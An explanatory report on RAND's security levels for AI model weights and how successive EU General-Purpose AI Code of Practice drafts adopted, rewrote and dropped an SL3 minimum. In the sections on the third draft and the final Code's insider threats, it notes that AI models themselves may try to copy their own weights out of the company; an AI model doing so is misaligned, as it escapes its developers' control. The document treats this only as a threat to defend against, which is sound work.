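# RAND Security Levels in Government Guidance and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

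## RAND's five security levels and the kinds of official text that use them

RAND's security levels are a five-step scale for how well an AI developer protects its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, published the scale in 2024. Each level corresponds to the strongest class of attacker that the developer's defences should stop, from amateur hackers at SL1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Several AI developers soon cited the scale in their safety policies, and officials used it too. An earlier draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that model providers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, set a RAND level as a minimum, but the final text omits this minimum.

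How much such borrowing matters depends on what officials took from RAND and on the legal force of the text they put it in. A RAND level in a discarded draft is not binding, but a statute can require a company to keep out the attackers RAND described even if the statute doesn't mention RAND.

### Why stolen weights matter

A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can filter dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without those safeguards.

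RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why the weights in particular need protection. They are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model: data, research and computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated that running a finished model then cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from them anyway. The developer cannot take stolen weights back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

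Companies already have commercial reasons to prevent model theft. But if a stolen model endangers the public, much of the damage falls on people who had no say in the company's security budget. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone would not solve the problem. RAND acknowledged that the argument does not apply once a developer has published a model's weights, because guarding its own copies achieves nothing when anyone can download them.

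### Five classes of attacker, five levels

RAND's researchers based the scale on attackers' capabilities. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information-security specialists, and sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The classes combine skill, money, staff, infrastructure and existing access into a single ranking. By definition, each class can do everything the class below it can.

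The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and cracked passwords to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins, and most had real precedents. For each vector, the experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how feasible it was for each class of attacker to use it against an average technology company. RAND assigned defences against that vector to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. After further rounds of consultation, it also added measures for other reasons, such as the need for backup when one defence fails.

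| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who that includes | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups when the target is a low priority | Weights kept on servers only; mandatory external security reviews |
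| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Copy-resistant software interfaces to the weights; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to run over 100 such operations a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
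| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

SL3 differs from SL2 in covering employees who might copy the weights. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, but warned that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore patch its software, encrypt its disks and train its staff, reach SL2, and still lose the weights to a disgruntled engineer. SL3 requires the company to reduce the number of people with access and have them work through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

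The TEMPEST attack, in which a spy reconstructs data from signals that electronic equipment leaks, illustrates the difference between SL3 and SL4. RAND's SL4 measures are the first to include protection against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks. Attackers at that level may also hold large stocks of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack vectors probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

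SL4 and SL5 are harder to tell apart because the attackers can be the same people. The levels differ in how much a state cares about a particular target. An official text that mentions only "state actors" could therefore resemble either level, and the gap between them is large. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unattainable at the time and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

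### The goal of a level and its benchmark

Each level has a goal, which is to stop a certain class of attacker, and a benchmark, which is the list of concrete measures RAND expects a developer to need to meet that goal. The two are easy to confuse because "SL3" can refer to either, but what a developer has to do to meet the goal is very different from what it has to do to meet the benchmark.

Completing the benchmark does not prove that a developer has met the goal. RAND offered the measures as estimated minimum requirements, and gave the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has left a second, less secure copy of the weights where a thief could steal it. A developer might also meet the goal in a somewhat different way from the one RAND listed. But if a company's defences consistently fall below the benchmark, experts would doubt that the company can stop the attackers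 in question.

RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls them preliminary. The levels also don't specify which models need which protection, so whoever sets the requirement has to decide that.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's definitions reflect some of this doubt. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

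These caveats matter when official text adopts only the goal or only the benchmark of a RAND security level. If a regulator adopts only the goal, every provider knows whom to keep out, but two providers can claim success with very different defences. RAND saw the same problem in flexible security frameworks that let each organisation define its own requirements. If a regulator adopts only the benchmark, an inspector has something to check, but the list dates from 2024 and RAND itself expected it to need corrections. A company working through the list may also neglect a weakness peculiar to its own systems. RAND acknowledged the risks of both approaches and responded by publishing goals and benchmarks together, with room for adaptation.

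In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), which applies the same method to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Such knowledge can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so the central defence is compartmentalisation, which reduces the number of people and machines that hold the whole picture. The report identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker. Like the weight levels, these describe what protection would take and are not rules. They build on the weight levels without replacing them, and a company might sensibly aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. Any official text from before July 2026 that cites a RAND level must be referring to the scale for weights.

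### What force an official text has

A statute binds the people and companies it covers, and regulators or courts can enforce it. An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It affects private companies only when agencies act on it using powers they already hold, such as those over purchasing or export licences, and a later president can revoke it. An agency rule binds companies much as a statute does, provided the agency stays within the powers a statute has given it. Guidance from a cyber security agency or an AI safety institute binds nobody by itself, though a contract or a later rule can make it compulsory. A draft has no force, but it is evidence of what its writers were prepared to ask for.

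The Code is a voluntary text about how to meet a legal duty, so it fits none of these descriptions neatly. Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Models with systemic risk are roughly those whose most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

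The article does not specify which attackers the protection must be adequate against. The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, and suggests securing the weights, among other things, as a way to meet the duty. It does not specify a security level or a class of attacker either. A scale like RAND's could fill this gap, and the EU tried to fill it in the Code.

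Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates the writing of codes of practice. The codes should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission publishes its assessment of whether they do. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules. CADE reported that the Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code met the requirements of both articles. Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, concerns the Article 55 duties, and the Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

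In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission promised signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways. But the legal commentary *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) advises that signing does not create a presumption of conformity, which would require the regulator to treat a provider as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary.

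Article 55(2) of the Act supports this reading. It allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European standard made at the Commission's request. The next sentence of the article grants a presumption of conformity only for compliance with harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states explicitly that they do not grant a presumption of conformity.

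The same regulation took away a route by which the Code might have become something stronger. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply the law, and give it "a general validity within the Union". That power is gone. The amendment has left a loose end, since Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not follow an "approved" code. But recital 41 indicates that providers may rely on a code which the Commission has assessed as adequate, so the missing approval should not count against signatories. (The recital cites Article 54(2) at this point, apparently a slip for 55(2).)

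The Code is thus an accepted way for a provider to show the Commission that it complies. Signing makes this easier, but the Commission may still find the provider's security inadequate. A provider that doesn't sign has the same cybersecurity duty and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

According to the Council of the EU's text of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model, request measures to bring a provider into compliance, and restrict or recall the model. If a provider under scrutiny offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A security commitment could therefore become an obligation for that provider but not for the rest of the industry.

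### Three degrees of borrowing

Official texts use RAND's work, or something like it, in three ways. The most demanding is a required minimum, where the text sets a RAND level that a developer must meet. A clause calling for "at least SL3" would be one. The second is an optional yardstick, where the text cites RAND's report as one of several references a developer may use to describe its security. The loosest is an unnamed attacker class, where the text describes the same attackers as a RAND level, such as criminal groups and insiders, without mentioning RAND.

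How much a text borrows from RAND does not determine how binding it is. A voluntary code that sets a RAND level as a required minimum binds only its signatories, while a statute that describes a class of attackers without naming the RAND level binds everyone it covers. "At least SL3" could refer to the attackers a developer must withstand, the security measures it must adopt, or both, and if the drafter does not specify, the developer can choose the easier reading. A text that only describes the attackers adopts RAND's goal but not its measures.

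It is also the hardest of the three to trace. RAND's 2024 report noted that developers' existing voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's from 2023, often defined their own security levels by the attackers a model should withstand, and RAND designed its scale to align with them. The drafters of a government text that lists criminals, insiders and states in ascending order may therefore have drawn on RAND, a company policy, or neither.

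## How the EU Code's drafts set a minimum level and the final text removed it

The EU Code's drafters published three drafts before the final text, with notes explaining many of their changes, and named RAND in two of the drafts. They made RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) a minimum in December 2024, rewrote that minimum in March 2025 and dropped it from the final text in July 2025. The final Code's security clauses cite RAND's report once, as an example of guidance with which a provider can compare its security.

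The notes record why the drafters introduced SL3 and why they rewrote it, but the Code contains no explanation of why they removed it. Industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register only partly support the obvious guess that AI companies asked them to remove it.

### Four texts in eight months

The AI Office picked thirteen independent experts to lead the four working groups that wrote the Code. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards, which covered security. The experts began work in October 2024 and published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November, with comments due by the 28th. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out on 19 December, three weeks after that deadline. Its drafters warned that they had had little time and that significant changes were likely. Comments closed on 15 January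 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March.

The AI Act called for a finished Code by 2 May, but the experts missed that date. The final wording on security came out on 10 July in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

The drafters received 427 submissions before they started writing, another 354 on the first draft, and 336 on the second. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked participants to rate each measure and comment on it. The drafters summarised the replies on security in a phrase or two and gave no tallies, so their notes don't show how many respondents objected to a particular clause. The chairs also met representatives of member states and of the European Parliament, and held workshops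 for model providers.

| Text | Minimum level | If states may attack | Status of the listed measures | What it covers besides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | None | No rule | Possibilities | Assets and information needed to train or use the model |
| Second draft | RAND SL3 benchmark | SL4 or above encouraged | Required | Associated assets, such as algorithmic insights |
| Third draft | RAND SL3 goal "or equivalent" | SL4 or equivalent required | Illustrative examples | Algorithmic insights, training data, training code |
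| Final text | None; the provider sets its own goal | The provider's goal must include the attackers it expects | Required, unless the provider substitutes something that achieves the same objective | Physical infrastructure |

### An open question becomes a minimum

The first draft mentioned neither RAND nor a security level. Under Sub-Measure 12.2, providers would describe in their own safety frameworks how they would protect unreleased weights in proportion to the risk. The protection "could entail" guarding weights in storage, in transit and in use, controlling and monitoring access, commissioning security tests and accredited reviews, and screening for insiders. RAND recommended measures of all these kinds, but they are common in security work, so the overlap is weak evidence that the drafters drew on RAND.

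Below the clause, the drafters asked which cybersecurity standards should apply to models at each tier of risk, and how those standards should differ from those in other fields.

The drafters answered their own question in Commitment 12 of the second draft. Signatories would adopt security strong enough to stop insiders and determined, well-funded non-state attackers, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". According to the accompanying note, respondents had wanted more concrete mitigations, so the drafters specified a level they believed appropriate and anticipated feedback on it.

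This wording borrowed its description of the attackers from the goal of RAND's SL3, and "benchmark" is RAND's word for its list of concrete measures. Read strictly, the commitment obliged a signatory to follow RAND's SL3 list as well as the measures that the drafters themselves had listed, from password policies to background checks. The drafters may not have meant this, since "benchmark" can also mean a general yardstick and "in line with" is loose. But the draft's own lists were clearly compulsory. Each began with "This will include, but is not limited to", and the drafters proposed targets such as applying the security measures to 100% of the copies of unreleased weights.

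The drafts encouraged, but did not require, signatories to aim for SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal the weights. A company that expected such an attempt could therefore stop at SL3 and still comply.

For safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, the same drafters instead favoured judging providers by outcomes, because a fixed set of mitigations "may be outdated (or worse, actively counterproductive) in the future". The difference is defensible, since the drafters noted that few safety techniques are known to work, whereas companies have been patching software and encrypting disks for decades. But security practices also go out of date, and industry made this complaint about Commitment 12.

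### From the benchmark to the goal

Commitment II.7 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required security that would meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The draft's official edition links to RAND's 2024 report, so SL3 refers to the scale in that report. In a note on the change, the drafters wrote that because respondents had found the security measures too prescriptive, they had adopted "an outcome-based approach" built on the SL3 goal, without prescribing particular tools or techniques.

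The December draft required signatories to encrypt stored weights to a stated strength and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. In the March draft, this measure became one of seven "illustrative examples" joined by "or", and a provider could leave it out if its other defences would still stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The change gave security teams room to use better methods, but it made compliance harder for the AI Office to check. An official can check whether a disk is encrypted, but needs expert judgement to decide whether a company's defences as a whole would defeat a well-funded criminal group.

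Providers' security measures still had to be in line with up-to-date technical standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and NIST 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls. These standards apply to many kinds of organisations and, unlike RAND's levels, don't rank attackers of AI developers.

The words "or equivalent" allowed a provider to use another scale, perhaps its own, if it aimed to stop attackers of the same strength. The drafters didn't define equivalence. They included the phrase in the Commitment and in the clause on SL4, but not in the five detailed Measures on security practices, each of which required "at least the RAND SL3 security goal". The omission was probably a mistake, though a strict reader could have argued that only RAND's own goal counted.

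The drafters tightened the rule on state attackers while loosening the rules on methods. Measure II.7.8 provided that signatories "shall" research and implement security in line with at least SL4, or an equivalent, if they "reasonably foresee security threats from RAND OC4-level adversaries". The December draft had only encouraged this. The word "reasonably" meant that a provider could not avoid the duty simply by failing to consider intelligence agencies. SL5 appeared in the Commitment as an example of a higher goal, but no Measure specified when a provider would need it.

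Measure II.7.8 was the most demanding use of RAND's work in any version of the Code, because it made one of RAND's attacker classes the trigger for an obligation. A provider facing state attackers would have had a heavier duty under the third draft than under the second, so the drafting was not a steady retreat from SL3.

The drafters also made two smaller changes. They loosened the requirements by letting providers give priority to the riskiest models and versions, for example later snapshots of a model in training over earlier ones. They widened the requirements by counting AI models themselves as possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based an early template for safety frameworks on the third draft, including its SL3 minimum.

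### The provider sets the goal

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues replaced the minimum with a "Security Goal" that each signatory writes for itself, stating which attackers its security must stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The goal must also take account of the model's current and expected capabilities.

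These categories resemble the attackers in SL3, but the final text is not equivalent to SL3. Both earlier versions of the commitment described the outsiders as motivated and well resourced. The final version does not, so it also covers an amateur with downloaded hacking tools who does not work for a state. RAND puts amateurs in OC1 and cybercrime syndicates in OC3, and the final wording leaves the provider to decide which of them it refers to.

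The rule on state attackers also no longer refers to SL4 or any other level. A provider that expects intelligence agencies to attack must include them in its Security Goal, but without a level, the wording does not distinguish the attackers in SL4 from those in SL5.

The final text still cites RAND's report in its rules on the Model Report, the document that a signatory sends to the AI Office when it places a model on the market. The signatory must explain in it how its security meets the Security Goal, including how far it follows international standards or "other relevant guidance". RAND's report is the only document named there, as an example of such guidance. A signatory may use a different reference, and no clause requires it to reach a particular RAND level.

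The drafters also made the measures firmer again. Most of the third draft's illustrative examples returned in an appendix as measures that a signatory must implement, unless it adopts an alternative that achieves the same objective and justifies the substitution to the AI Office. The March draft had fixed the strength of the attacker and left the methods open, but the July text set default methods and no longer specified the attacker's strength. A general wish for more flexibility would not have led the drafters to restore the list, so it alone does not explain why SL3 disappeared.

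The final text also covers fewer kinds of secret. The second draft required signatories to protect "unreleased algorithmic insights", the know-how behind a model, and the third added training data and training code. In the final text, Commitment 6 covers models and their physical infrastructure, and the specific measures against theft concern the model's parameters. Training data is mentioned only in connection with tampering. The security clauses no longer name the know-how behind a model, though a provider that secures its network will still protect some of it.

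This retreat was arguably sensible, because the drafts applied a scale for protecting weights to insights, which are a very different kind of secret. Encrypting files does not stop an engineer from explaining a training method to a friend at a rival company. In December 2024, a provider trying to meet the SL3 benchmark for its insights would have had no benchmark designed for them, because RAND's separate levels for insights were still more than a year away.

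### What the industry papers asked for

The public lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, contains three papers on the drafts. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* says it is shared feedback from a group of model providers but does not name them. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* make similar arguments and identify no author in their text. The papers are evidence of what some companies wanted, but they cannot be attributed to a particular company.

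In their joint position paper, the providers criticized Commitment 12 as an "overly prescriptive approach to cybersecurity". They said it relied on untested controls, burdened companies disproportionately and conflicted with European security standards, which they did not name. They asked the drafters to delete the measures on stored weights and on access to weights, arguing that intellectual property law already protects the weights.

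These objections vary in quality. Email filters and software updates are well tested. The objection that measures are untested applies better to confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep weights encrypted while a model is running, and which the drafters required only "once available and practical". The argument from intellectual property is weak. Intellectual property law lets a company sue a thief it can identify, which is little help against a foreign criminal group, and it does nothing for members of the public harmed by a stolen model. Article 55 of the AI Act requires cybersecurity for this kind of model.

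The paper's narrower complaints line up closely with later edits:

| Complaint about the second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| "Algorithmic insights" is unclear | Kept, as an example of information critical to training | Gone from the security clauses |
| "Non-controlled devices" is unclear | "Unmanaged devices" | "Unmanaged devices" |
| Providers should not have to store weights on dedicated devices | An optional example | Gone |
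| Confidential computing "once available and practical" creates uncertainty | "If feasible", as an optional example | "As appropriate" |
| Disclosing where weights are stored is a security risk | The register of locations becomes "secure" and "internal" | The same |

Other respondents may have raised the same points, so the match does not prove that this paper caused the edits. It does suggest that the drafters took detailed industry criticism of the measures seriously. But in the final text they kept the sections on stored weights and on access to weights, which the providers wanted deleted.

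The paper does not mention RAND or SL3. Its complaint about dedicated devices was that the drafters should be "focusing on outcome-based security goals". The SL3 goal in the third draft was such a goal, so by March the providers had received what they asked for on this point.

*Key opportunities for improvement* does not mention RAND either. It asked for security measures that were "more risk-based and outcome-oriented", with technical standards supplying the details. The request for "risk-based" measures bears more directly on the minimum, because if SL3 applies to every model with systemic risk, a barely qualifying model needs the same basic protection as the most dangerous one. A company could support the move from measures to goals and still object to having the same goal as every other company.

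Surprisingly, *Key Considerations on the third draft* raises no objection to SL3. The paper goes through the draft in detail and proposes amendments on external testing, evaluation teams' qualifications, multilingual evaluations and near-miss reporting. It mentions Commitment II.7 only in lists of overlapping commitments that it recommends merging or simplifying. Either the SL3 minimum was acceptable or other issues took priority. Hundreds of people and organisations took part in the consultations, so other companies may well have objected to SL3 in submissions or in the provider workshops.

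Support for a minimum is harder to trace. The drafters' note of December 2024 shows that some respondents to the first draft wanted more concrete mitigations, but not who they were or whether any of them suggested SL3. The note of March 2025 mentions complaints about prescriptiveness and proportionality, but nobody defending SL3 or asking for SL4. HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* describes how the company urged the drafters to include simulated attacks, channels for reporting flaws and payments to outsiders who find them. These requests concern methods rather than a minimum level, and HackerOne had a commercial interest in them because it sells security testing.

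### Why the minimum may have gone

The drafters documented the change from benchmark to goal, and the industry papers confirm their account. Unlike the drafts, the final commitment has no note of changes, so the reason for removing the minimum level has to be inferred from the wording and the circumstances.

Industry's dislike of prescriptive security does not explain the removal of the minimum level well. The drafters had already met that objection in March by making the measures optional in the third draft, and in July they brought most of the measures back. If they had wanted to please companies that opposed detailed lists, they would have kept the third draft's structure.

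A better explanation may be that the drafters cut what they could not find in the AI Act, which contains no RAND level and does not mention algorithmic insights. The final Commitment 6 repeats Article 55's requirement of "an adequate level" of protection almost word for word, while neither the second nor the third draft used that phrase in the commitment. The drafters had already narrowed a duty to publish safety documents in the third draft, saying they wanted "to better align with the AI Act". All three industry papers criticized parts of the Code for going beyond the law.

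Legal alignment cannot fully explain the removal of SL3, however. A code of practice exists to make vague duties concrete, so it could have included SL3 even though the Act does not mention it. The final text contains many other details that the Act lacks, including the strength of encryption.

The drafters may also have worried about proportionality. The providers' joint position paper warned that a growing number of models would cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which the law presumes systemic risk. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier, and SL3 is expensive for these weaker models. In the second draft, the drafters assumed that only a few models would qualify and promised to consider a tiered system if they were wrong. By the third draft, in March, they thought that information from the AI Office supported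 this assumption. They therefore had no evident reason at that point to expect many weaker models to qualify, though they may have changed their minds by July. The final text links the Security Goal to a model's capabilities, as one would expect if proportionality was the motive.

The drafters also faced pressure to keep the Code acceptable to companies, which can refuse to sign it and would then not be bound by any minimum it set. The joint paper told the drafters that "proportionality and feasibility" would help the Code to be "broadly adopted". However, nothing in the papers shows that SL3 in particular put any company off signing.

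The final wording best fits an explanation that combines legal alignment and proportionality. This is an inference from the text, and it does not establish who argued for the change or when.

### Should the Code have kept a minimum?

One argument for a fixed minimum is that much of the harm from a theft may fall on people outside the company. A provider that chooses which attackers to resist is also choosing how much risk to impose on others, and it can save money by setting a less ambitious goal. The drafters' principles called for measures that were "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention". Letting a company set the target against which officials will judge it fits poorly with that principle.

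A common minimum also makes companies easier to compare. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one aims to stop cybercrime syndicates while the other aims to stop opportunistic hackers and careless staff. Under the third draft, the AI Office could have told the second company that its goal was too low. Under the final text, the Office must first argue that the company has misjudged its attackers or its model, which the company can dispute.

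Another problem is that a company may not discover how dangerous a model is until it has trained and tested it, and by then a thief may already have the weights. The final text partly addresses this by requiring providers to consider expected capabilities, but a provider can understate a forecast more easily than it can get around a fixed rule.

The best argument against a minimum level is that some models are less dangerous than others. Protection against organised crime and determined insiders means restricting staff access, building special software and slowing research down. If a model is not very dangerous, the money spent on this might do more good elsewhere. A rule in the Code is also slow to change. The drafters recommended a review every two years, with a faster route for emergencies, while a provider can raise its own Security Goal whenever the threat grows. RAND also did not design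 its levels as a compliance regime.

The third draft set SL3 as a goal and left the methods open, so some common objections don't apply to it, such as that a list of controls will age or will suit one company's systems better than another's. A company facing state attackers also could not have treated SL3 as sufficient, because Measure II.7.8 required more. Anyone who opposes the minimum as it stood in March 2025 has to argue that some models with systemic risk do not need protection from criminal syndicates and insiders.

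Some models may not need SL3, but the final text already exempts from its security commitment any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption removes the clearest cases in which SL3 would waste money, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. The remaining models are at least as capable as anything the public can download, and it is hard to see why protecting them against well-funded criminal groups should be optional.

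The AI Office would still have faced a difficult judgement with a fixed goal, because no company can prove in advance that it would defeat a determined syndicate, and RAND's experts disagreed about some details of SL3. Officials would have had to examine specific defences either way, and the restored list of measures is more useful for this than the third draft's optional examples. The drafters could have kept both the SL3 goal and the default list, and the substitution rule would have preserved most of the flexibility providers had asked for.

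## What the final Code requires of a provider's security

The final Code names no RAND level as a minimum, but its glossary describes the weakest attacker that a signatory's security goal may be built around, and that description comes close to SL3. Above that minimum, the provider decides how ambitious to be and must justify the decision to the AI Office.

### Which models need protection

Commitment 6 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models and their physical infrastructure. The phrase comes from the AI Act, and Samwald and colleagues take it to require that security keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable under Commitment 4, the Code's general rule on how much risk a provider may run. The duty begins during development and ends only when the provider publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, so a retired model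 on a backup drive still needs protection.

The Code exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a freely downloadable one, but it does not define "inferior". A model might be worse than the best downloadable model at programming but better at biology. Elsewhere, the Code lets a provider treat a new model as no riskier than an older one only if its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher, apart from negligible differences, but the exemption contains no such test. Under the Code, readers should interpret its measures in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so the better reading is that a model must be inferior in the capabilities that make it dangerous, though a provider could argue that its model qualifies because it scores lower on average.

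The exemption also grows over time, because each stronger model that a developer publishes can release some closed models from Commitment 6. Read literally, the clause requires only that the parameters be available for download, so even a leak of one company's best model could free its competitors from the commitment. Those competitors would still have their duty under Article 55, which a voluntary code cannot waive.

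### The attackers a provider must name

Under Measure 6.1, the Security Goal must cover "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and any other attackers the provider expects. The glossary prevents the provider from taking an outside attacker to mean a teenager with downloaded tools rather than a criminal syndicate, though the wording of Measure 6.1 alone seems to allow either reading.

The Code's glossary defines non-state external threats as operations by attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. These attackers spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. The glossary also defines "including", which introduces the list in Measure 6.1, as marking a minimum. A provider that plans only for weaker outside attackers therefore breaches Measure 6.1, regardless of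 how it assesses its own model.

This definition seems to be borrowed from RAND (2024), because it specifies all five factors that RAND combined in its attacker classes. Ten professionals with a million euros are much stronger than the individual hackers in OC2 and much weaker than a major intelligence agency, so the closest match is OC3.

The final Code thus still requires a signatory with a non-exempt model to protect, at minimum, against a class of attacker that it defines but does not name. This class includes well-funded criminals, so dropping the words "RAND SL3" changed less than the wording of the commitment suggests. The Code did lose its link to a published scale and the separate SL4 rule for state attackers. A criminal group with €5 million to spend exceeds the definition, so a provider has to plan for one only if it expects such an attack.

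The Code requires more than SL3 on insider threats. Its glossary lists senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, much as RAND does, but also includes accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy their own weights out. A provider that copied the SL3 goal word for word would have to add both.

The Code sets no minimum for security against state attackers and leaves the provider to judge whether to expect them. But as a model improves, the provider will find it harder to defend a claim that no intelligence agency would want it.

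### From the goal to the measures

Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" measures that meet the Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. Here too, "including" marks a minimum, so a provider that has implemented the whole appendix must do more if the attackers covered by its goal could still get past its security. RAND likewise warned that implementing everything on its own lists might not be enough.

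Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a default method. For example, one objective is to reduce the risk of social engineering, in which attackers trick employees into helping them, and the default method is to filter email for suspicious links and attachments. A provider may replace the method but not the objective. The Code says a provider might do so because of its organisation or digital infrastructure, for example. Cost is not among the examples, though the list is not exhaustive.

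A provider may also phase the measures in as the model's capabilities grow, which is sensible while a model is early in training and cannot yet do much. The goal, however, must already reflect the capabilities the model is expected to have. Starting the measures late is also risky, because an intruder who enters while the model is weak and lightly guarded may still be inside the network when training finishes. RAND observed that most advanced persistent threats, meaning long-running covert intrusions by capable attackers, go undiscovered for years.

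### What the RAND clause asks for

Measure 7.3(3) sets out what the provider must tell the AI Office about security in its Model Report. It must describe:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures it has implemented;
- how those measures meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report;
- why any substitute achieves the same objective as the measure it replaces.

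The provider must describe how far its security aligns with a document of its choice, but there is no minimum level of alignment. A company can meet this requirement by discussing only ISO/IEC 27001, or by discussing RAND's report and admitting that its security falls short of most of the report's recommendations.

A provider must compare its measures with the guidance, so the relevant comparison is with RAND's benchmarks, not the goals of its levels. The clause doesn't say which level's benchmark to use. A provider could report nearly complete alignment with the SL2 list, which would sound better than partial alignment with SL3 but give the Office less information. A useful answer would name the level, list the missing measures and explain why the attackers in the Security Goal would fail even without them.

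The free choice of document also makes providers harder to compare. If one company uses RAND's report and another uses ISO/IEC 27001, an official has to work out how the two correspond before judging whose weights are safer. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help signatories apply the Code coherently. Signatories could use it to agree on a common reference.

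### Two providers with similar models

Suppose two invented signatories, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model that is more capable than any model the public can download. Tests show that both models could help an inexperienced attacker carry out serious cyberattacks. Alder adopts a security goal equal to SL3 that also covers the extra insiders listed in the glossary. Birch adopts a goal roughly equal to SL2. Their Model Reports might contain the following.

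| What the provider must explain | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Security Goal | Well-funded criminal groups, malicious staff, infiltrators, models that try to copy themselves, accidental leaks | Lone professional hackers and careless employees |
| Measures in place | Every default in Appendix 4, plus tighter limits on staff access | Every default except background checks |
| How the measures meet the goal | Ten hired testers failed to reach the weights in three months | One hired tester failed to get in within two weeks |
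| Alignment with standards or guidance | RAND's SL3 measures, with a list of those it lacks | ISO/IEC 27001 only |
| Reasons for substitutes | None needed | Two employees must approve every access to the weights, so one infiltrator cannot copy them alone |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | A criminal group would probably fail, and the company sees no sign of interest from states | Few people would go to the trouble of stealing the model |

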